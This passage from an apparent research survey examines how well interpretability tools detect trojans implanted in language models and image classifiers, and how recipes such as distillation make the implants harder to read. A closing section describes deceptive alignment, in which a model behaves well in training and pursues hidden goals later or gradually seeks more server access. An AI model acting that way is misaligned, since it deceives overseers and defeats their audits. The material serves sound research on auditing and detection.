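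The cryptographic results also have little bearing on trojans implanted through poisoned labels, which make up most of the trojans in benchmarks. Kaneko argues that an attacker who poisons labels relies on ordinary training to teach the model a rule for which inputs are triggers, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn the rule by running the same training. A rule too hard for the defender to learn this way would also be too hard for the attacker to implant. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no working trojan that the defender couldn't reconstruct.

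This depends on the defender having examples of the trigger, which are usually the hardest thing to get. Kaneko also limits the result to reconstructing the rule, and treats detecting a trojan and removing it as separate problems. Removal experiments support this separation. SEAM needs no knowledge of the trigger, and Bouger and colleagues suppressed trojans that their training never targeted. Kim and colleagues' code trojans survived fine-tuning on prompts that contained the trigger, so knowing the trigger doesn't guarantee removal.

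## How far results on implanted trojans can be trusted

In all of these tests, the tester implants a behaviour in a network, and the method of implanting it can leave its own traces. A tool that detects those traces could do well on implanted behaviours and still miss a flaw that arose during ordinary training.

### Traces of narrow training

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Julian Minder and colleagues measured how obvious these traces can be. Of their 33 model organisms, 20 had learned false facts from fictional documents, for example about baking a cake. Six had learned to give bad advice, six to keep a word secret, and one to prefer cats.

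The team ran 10,000 passages of ordinary text through each organism and through the model it was made from. They recorded the activations in a middle layer at each of the first five tokens. If *h′<sub>ij</sub>* is the organism's activations at token *j* of passage *i*, and *h<sub>ij</sub>* is the original's, the average difference is

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i}\,(h'_{ij}-h_{ij})$$

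The passages were a general sample, so very few were about cakes or cats. If fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles those subjects, this average should contain almost no information about them.

The difference revealed a great deal about the organisms' training. One method inserts it into a prompt that makes the model repeat its latest input, so that the model turns the difference into words. For the organism that preferred cats, these words included "cat", "kitty" and "tiger". Another method adds the difference to the activations while the organism answers an unrelated request. With the difference added, the organism trained on risky financial advice responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by recommending high-growth stocks.

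The team then gave these readings to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also ask each organism five questions. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of the organisms and specific details for 30%. An agent without the readings identified the subject for 39% and specific details for 1%, even with 50 questions. With the readings and no questions, the agent identified the subject for 82%.

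A flaw from ordinary training would probably be much harder to find this way. Minder and colleagues report that chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no readable traces. They also compared some of the false-fact organisms with the model from before chat training, so that the difference included everything the model had learned in chat training. The agent still did about as well, because the false facts stood out.

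The cause seems to be overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by representing cakes regardless of what it is reading. To test this, the team found the direction in which the organism's activations differ from the original model's, and replaced the organism's activations along that direction with the original's. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning documents, as expected, but improved them on ordinary text for two of the three models. The result for the third, Gemma, was unclear, because replacing its activations along other directions did similar harm.

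Adding unrelated text to the training data should therefore help. Adding 4,000 ordinary passages to the 40,000 documents for each set of false facts made the traces much weaker. With 40,000 passages, the agent's average grade never exceeded the grade for naming the general subject. However, the extra text also weakened Llama 3.2 1B's belief in the false facts.

Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *Narrow finetuning is different*, also point out that a narrow dataset does little to control how the model behaves elsewhere, and that what the model learns may be fragile. For example, *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that further training on harmless data could erase an implanted behaviour while preserving the model's abilities. But Cloud and Slocum note that companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data and deploy them, so an auditor might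 find such traces in practice too.

### One behaviour, seven recipes

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of implantation matters. They implanted three harmless behaviours in two small language models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Some of the resulting models believed eight false facts about baking, some favoured Italian dishes whenever food came up, and some mentioned submarines in any conversation about the military. The team used seven recipes:

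| What the model learns from | When | Unrelated data added? |
|---|---|---|
| Example conversations that show the behaviour | After normal training | One version with, one without |
| Fictional documents, such as news articles and advertisements, that contain the behaviour | After normal training | One version with, one without |
| Pairs of answers, of which the preferred one shows the behaviour | After normal training | One version with, one without |
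| Pairs of answers from the model's original training, with the behaviour worked into some of them | During normal training | Already part of a broad dataset |

The recipes that use pairs of answers rely on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one. The last recipe is the most realistic. OLMo's developers published its training data, so Szablewski and colleagues could repeat the model's DPO stage with some of the data changed. The model then learns the behaviour along with everything else at that stage, as it might pick up a natural flaw.

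A model that mentions submarines in 90% of military conversations is probably easier to diagnose than one that does so in 30%, regardless of the training recipe. The team therefore adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate until all the models with a given behaviour showed it about equally often. On new prompts, almost all of them had rates within six percentage points of the rate for the model made with the integrated recipe. When the relevant subject didn't come up, the behaviour appeared in 0.14% of answers on average and never in more than 1%. The team also left the submarine models trained on documents out of the main results, because the ordinary outputs of some of these models could give an investigator strong hints.

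They tested four tools. Activation oracles and the logit lens work as they did in AuditBench, and steering uses the same activation differences that Minder and colleagues studied. The Jacobian lens is a version of the logit lens that corrects for how representations change from layer to layer.

Some models were much easier to read than others, even though the behaviours were equally frequent. For activation oracles and steering, the integrated recipe nearly always produced the hardest or second-hardest models. The order of the other recipes changed with the behaviour, the tool and the base model. Replacing existing submarine examples with synthetic ones also made the models harder to read, even with the recipe and the frequency of the behaviour unchanged.

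Random variation in training doesn't seem to explain this. The team trained the OLMo baking models three times with the data in different orders and got similar results. However, the tools generally did badly on the baking models, so the results had less room to vary.

Adding unrelated data had no consistent effect in eight comparisons using activation oracles. It made the behaviour harder to identify in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. This seems to conflict with the earlier result from Minder and colleagues, who kept the number of false-fact documents fixed when they added other text, so the implanted belief could weaken. Szablewski and colleagues instead adjusted the training to keep the behaviour equally frequent. Some of the apparent benefit of mixing may therefore have come from implanting the behaviour less firmly, though the two teams also used different tools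 and extra data.

### Implanting a behaviour by distillation

The largest drop came from adding a step called distillation. The team first implanted a behaviour in one model, the teacher, and collected its answers to many prompts. They then fine-tuned a clean model, the student, on those answers. They always paired an OLMo teacher with a Gemma student or vice versa, because a student built from the same base model as its teacher can pick up the teacher's traits from data that seem unrelated to them.

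The team made 96 students, excluded one that produced incoherent text, and tried to match each student's rate of the behaviour to its teacher's. An investigator using activation oracles correctly identified the behaviour in directly trained models 41.1% of the time, about 2.5 times as often as in students of trained teachers (16.3%).

The success rate depended heavily on the teacher's own training. It was 28.9% when the teacher had learned from example conversations, 21.7% when it had learned from documents, and 5.6% when it had learned through DPO. The rate for models made with the integrated recipe was 10.8%. Distillation also takes much less compute than repeating a stage of the original training, and it doesn't require the original data.

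Szablewski and colleagues suggest that directly trained models are easy to read partly because their training text is stylistically unnatural. A distilled student is trained only on its teacher's answers, which show the behaviour in the teacher's ordinary style. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of style from the other changes distillation makes.

The models had only about a billion weights and the behaviours were harmless, so these effects could be much larger or smaller in a bigger model with a dangerous behaviour. But a tool's success rate on one model organism clearly depends on both the tool and the recipe used to implant the behaviour. A benchmark with a single recipe could easily favour the wrong tool.

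### When implantation damages the model

Fine-tuning can also make a model less capable, which matters if a tool is meant for capable models. Wang and colleagues turn their comparisons with the original model into scores. For the general knowledge exam and for conversation quality, the score is

$$\min\left(\frac{\text{organism's result}}{\text{original's result}},\,1\right)$$

For the organisms with medical biases, they apply the same formula to ordinary medical questions.

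Two other scores measure naturalness. A judge model reads solutions to school mathematics problems and guesses whether the organism or the original wrote them. If it is right a fraction *d* of the time, the score for the reasoning is

$$\min\big(2(1-d),\,1\big)$$

A judge who can only guess is right half the time, which gives a score of 1. If the judge is right 75% of the time, the score is 0.5. For the activations, the team decodes 20 words at each position from the same kind of difference that Minder and colleagues used. The activation score is the share of those words that don't relate to the implanted behaviour.

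Some published organisms score poorly on these measures. Pando's models, each trained to follow a hidden decision rule, had learned to answer only "yes" or "no". Wang and colleagues examined 80 of the models trained without explanations. The average score for conversation was 0.857. For reasoning it was 0.467, which means the judge could tell the organisms from the original model roughly 77% of the time. When the team trained new models to follow the same rules with DPO, both scores rose significantly.

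DPO also damaged the medical organisms less than ordinary fine-tuning did, mainly because they kept more of their medical knowledge. Mixing in general conversations made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the organisms copied the style of the added text. With one dataset, 11.1% of their solutions contained bullet lists, compared with 1.5% of the original model's. Since these organisms' activations already looked natural without mixing, Wang and colleagues advise against mixing unless there is another reason for it.

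Instead, they recommend merging the fine-tuned model with the original:

$$W=(1-q)W_0+qW_1$$

Here *W*<sub>0</sub> is the original model's weights, *W*<sub>1</sub> is the fine-tuned model's, and *q* is between 0 and 1. If fine-tuning only added an adapter, so that *W*<sub>1</sub> = *W*<sub>0</sub> + *BA*, then

$$W=W_0+q\,BA$$

Merging therefore only weakens the adapter and involves no further training. In one model with the age bias, the bias appeared on 72% of relevant questions before merging and about as often at *q* = 0.8. As *q* decreased over the whole range, the medical accuracy score rose from 0.82 to 0.97 and the reasoning score from 0.91 to 1. But once *q* reached 0.6, the bias appeared less often than the team required, which limits how far a tester can merge.

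Damage matters because it was related to how well some tools worked. Wang and colleagues retested 19 of the Lottery's OLMo models. With the logit lens, they found more words related to the behaviour in models that had stayed closer to the original, with correlations of 0.76 for general knowledge, 0.61 for conversation and 0.58 for reasoning. In one pair of baking models, both showed the false beliefs about 71% of the time, but one repeated itself when asked ordinary questions. The logit lens revealed more baking-related words in the one that did not.

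Pando compared each model with its retrained version. The logit lens tended to improve most in the models whose general knowledge and conversation had improved most with retraining. Changes in the validation scores accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the logit lens's improvement. This comparison is more convincing than the first because both models in each pair follow the same rule. But retraining changed many things at once, so the comparison still doesn't establish that damage was the cause.

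### Why realistic models might be both easier and harder to read

The two teams seem to disagree, even though they used some of the same models. Wang and colleagues found that models closer to the original were easier to read with the logit lens, while Szablewski and colleagues found that their most realistic recipe usually produced models that were harder to read.

The two teams disagree partly because they mean different things by "realistic". Szablewski and colleagues are concerned with how the behaviour got into the model, while Wang and colleagues are concerned with the model's condition afterwards. A tester could work a behaviour into a broad dataset and still damage the model, or leave its abilities intact but make the behaviour obvious in its activations.

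The tools also differ. The integrated recipe did worst with activation oracles and steering. With the logit lens, the integrated model that favoured Italian food was an exception. Wang and colleagues measured their correlations for the Lottery with the logit lens, so these don't predict how well an oracle would work. The logit lens might decode less meaningful words from a damaged model's middle layers while the model still contains a large activation difference that an oracle can interpret.

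The distilled models may be hard to read because their training damaged them. The students learned from another model's outputs, and *Shared SFT Lessons* also reports that this kind of training can damage capability. If the students are damaged, their low scores would fit Wang and colleagues' findings, and distilled models would be a harder test without being a more realistic one. Szablewski and colleagues checked for basic coherence, but a model can pass that check and still have lost much of its knowledge. Measuring the students' general knowledge and conversation quality would help to show whether they are damaged.

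The relationship between damage and readability may also differ between behaviours. Among the medical organisms with the gender bias, the Jacobian lens found fewer relevant words in models with better conversation scores (correlation −0.40). Among those with the race bias, it found more relevant words in models with better medical accuracy (correlation 0.49). Pooling models with different behaviours, as with the 19 from the Lottery, could therefore produce a correlation that doesn't hold for each behaviour separately.

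Implanting a trojan can make a test too easy by leaving obvious traces, or too hard by damaging the model, and it can do both at once. A tester who reports only how often the trojan behaviour appears can't tell how much each effect has changed the result.

### Is a trojan different from any other feature?

Even a clean implant might be a poor substitute for a flaw nobody planted. Casper and colleagues warn that a network usually learns a very strong association between a trigger and its payload, so finding a trojan may be much easier than real debugging.

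Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that trojans are not a separate kind of thing from the patterns a network learns from ordinary data. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet. A network trained on these images becomes more likely to answer "cat" when someone pastes a hat onto a different animal. The hats are a trojan, but every altered training image still shows a cat with the correct label, and an ordinary dataset might contain many cats in hats by accident.

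An attacker may not need to alter the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and adding antlers to an image can make a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 label it "deer". Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack.

They show that existing defences all make such assumptions, and that each can fail. Some assume that a network represents poisoned images differently from clean ones, but an attacker can design the poisoned images to avoid this. Others assume that the trigger is small, but it can be a larger object, such as a hat. A third kind assumes that poisoned images don't help the network classify clean ones, but they may help if their labels are correct. A fourth assumes that a network can do well using only features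 that are more common than the poisoned images, but many useful features are rare.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let *g*(*k*) be how confidently a network gives the training label to images with a certain feature, on average, if *k* of its training images had that feature. The feature's strength is

$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

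Adding a photograph of a rare breed of dog to the training data might help a network a lot, but adding one with grass in it would make almost no difference. For a trojan, *g* starts low because a clean network does not respond to the trigger, and ends high because the attack works, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between.

To test this assumption, they trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each of eight attacks. For seven attacks, the estimated strength of the trigger separated poisoned images from clean ones with an AUC of at least 0.97. For the eighth, the AUC was only 0.61. That attack had poisoned 5% of the images, so a random half of the dataset contained about 1,250 of them, and adding one more had no effect. With smaller subsets, the AUC rose to 0.99. These calculations used the known list of poisoned images. Their detector, which doesn't have the list, had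 AUCs between 0.74 and 0.96.

If a trigger is just another feature, trojans are good tests because finding one requires some of the same abilities as finding an accidental association. But a tool that finds only the strongest features could pass the test and still miss most natural flaws. Testing with weaker trojans, such as the fork in the ImageNet benchmark, makes this less likely.

### Accidental weaknesses in clean networks

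Reese and colleagues looked for "natural" trojans in the TrojAI networks, weaknesses that no attacker planted but that someone could exploit like a trojan. For example, a network that identifies buildings in aerial photographs might learn to associate football pitches with schools. Someone could disguise a military base as a school by building a pitch on it.

In most of the detection rounds the researchers examined, between 4% and 14% of the clean networks were flagged as trojaned by at least half of the teams' best detectors. If these networks contained natural trojans, the detectors might have been right to flag them. In several rounds, the misclassified networks had undergone more adversarial training, which uses deliberately disturbed inputs to make a network more robust. In one text round, half of them had been trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 possible datasets.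 Networks trained on it may have learned bad shortcuts, or the detectors may have worked badly on those networks, so a false alarm alone doesn't establish that a network has a weakness.

The researchers then searched for weaknesses directly by optimising patches to fool clean and trojaned traffic-sign classifiers. They used three sizes of patch, placed either on the sign or in the background. In trojaned networks, the search sometimes rediscovered the planted trojan. Of the small on-sign patches that worked more than 80% of the time and were applied to a class with a planted trigger, 73% caused the planted mistake. After the researchers excluded patches that overlapped with a planted trojan, success rates were similar in the clean and trojaned networks.

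Optimised patches worked much better than patches filled with random noise or showing an unfamiliar sign, so covering part of the image doesn't by itself explain the result. Clean networks have weaknesses that a patch can exploit. But Reese and colleagues found these weaknesses less reliable than planted triggers, which worked almost every time, and don't think the weaknesses distorted the programme's results.

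A third experiment tried to identify natural weaknesses without optimising anything. The researchers trained a classifier on satellite photographs and checked whether its error rate for a type of building depended on something irrelevant, such as the time of day. If *p* is the error rate for *n* photographs taken in a certain period and *p′* is the error rate for the other *n′*, their score is

$$z=\frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^{*}(1-p^{*})\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

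where *p*\* is the error rate for all the photographs together. If the network misclassifies 40 of 400 photographs taken in the morning and 120 of 600 taken at other times, *z* is −4.2, which is unlikely to be chance.

For military facilities, *z* was −14.3 for photographs taken between eight and nine o'clock. This is far too large to be chance, even though the researchers tried many periods and kept the most extreme result. But the score measures a causal effect only if time of day is independent of everything else in the photograph. For the same buildings, one band of longitudes had an even more extreme score of −15.5, so the hour may partly indicate location. The researchers had not yet tested whether networks with high scores cause more false alarms.

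There is even less evidence for language models. The report has a chapter on natural trojans in these models, but its experiments examine only planted ones. In one experiment, the researchers measured attention, which determines how much a model uses each earlier word. Two trojaned versions of Gemma 2 gave more attention to their own trigger words than a clean version did. This result is evidence about planted triggers, but the researchers did not compare them with a natural trojan.

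### Trojans and deceptive models

Some researchers care about trojans mainly because they resemble a more serious problem, deceptive alignment. A deceptively aligned model would behave well during training because it expects its developers to change it otherwise, and would pursue its own goals once that was safe. In 2023, Casper argued that such a model looks much like a trojaned one to an engineer trying to debug it. In both, an input that is hard to find during development triggers bad behaviour, and a substantial part of the network probably helps produce it.

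If so, tools for examining a network's internals could have an advantage. A deceptive model might misbehave only when given an input that its developers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. The developers might still be able to change the model's activations so that it behaves as if it had received the factors. Researchers can test whether these tools have this advantage by using trojans with triggers that are hard to guess.

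Testers usually implant trojans by poisoning data, but deception would not arise that way, and crude poisoning may leave statistical traces that a deceptive model would lack. Casper pointed to work in which several trojan detectors failed just because the testers relabelled photographs that already contained a trigger object instead of pasting one in.

Charlie Steiner also objected, and Casper agreed, that most trojaned models misbehave as soon as the trigger appears, while a deceptive model might turn against its developers gradually. For example, an AI agent that manages a company's servers might ask each week for slightly more access than it needs. Each request might have a reasonable explanation, and no single one would be the payload. An attack success rate can't measure this, because a judge has to decide whether each output contains the payload. Casper suggested studying trojans whose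 effects are subtle in this way.

Steiner also noted that knowing what deception looks like is itself a problem. The ImageNet benchmark gave the tools the target class, but an auditor looking for deception would have no equivalent and might not recognise the behaviour even after seeing it.

Cloud and Slocum offer a partial defence of current model organisms. A model that schemes might represent scheming internally even in unrelated conversations, and its tendency to scheme might also be fragile. If so, the traces that narrow training leaves would be realistic in some model organisms. Nobody has a naturally deceptive model to compare them with.

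### What passing and failing are worth

Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how strongly failure on their benchmark counts against a tool, since the benchmark has only 12 trojans and relies on multiple-choice questions. Success is also hard to interpret if trojans are easier to find than natural flaws. Still, one result may be more informative than the other.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a tool can find natural flaws. By Bayes' rule, a test result changes the odds as follows:

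$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{tool can find natural flaws})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{tool cannot})}$$

Suppose 95% of good tools and 60% of bad ones can diagnose a model organism with obvious traces. Passing this test multiplies the odds that the tool is good by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, which is weak evidence. Failing multiplies them by 0.05/0.40, or about 0.13, which is strong evidence against the tool. These numbers are invented, but the same pattern will hold for any test that nearly all good tools pass and many bad ones fail.

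Now suppose the tester has damaged the organism, so that only 50% of good tools and 30% of bad ones succeed. A failure then multiplies the odds that the tool is good by 0.50/0.70, or about 0.7, which is only weak evidence against it. A failure is also weak evidence if the test doesn't suit the tool's purpose. A feature attribution method that can't find a trigger without a triggered image may still help explain a mistake someone has already seen.

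The best argument for keeping trojan tests as a minimum check is that a tool that can't find a strong, obvious trojan in an otherwise healthy network is unlikely to find a weaker flaw that nobody planted. Tests on natural flaws can't easily replace this check, because researchers first have to work out for themselves what the tool should find. Karvonen and colleagues did this for odd behaviours whose causes they could find by editing prompts, but many flaws won't be so easy to trace.

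A failure is informative only if the tester shows that the organism still works normally and that at least one other method can find the behaviour. Successes are more informative when the organisms are harder. Szablewski and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include several recipes for each behaviour, including distillation, and report how often the behaviour appears. Testers also need controls without the implanted behaviour, since a tool that reports submarines in every model would otherwise pass the submarine test. Casper and colleagues say researchers should also use the tools on real problems, where there is no planted answer.
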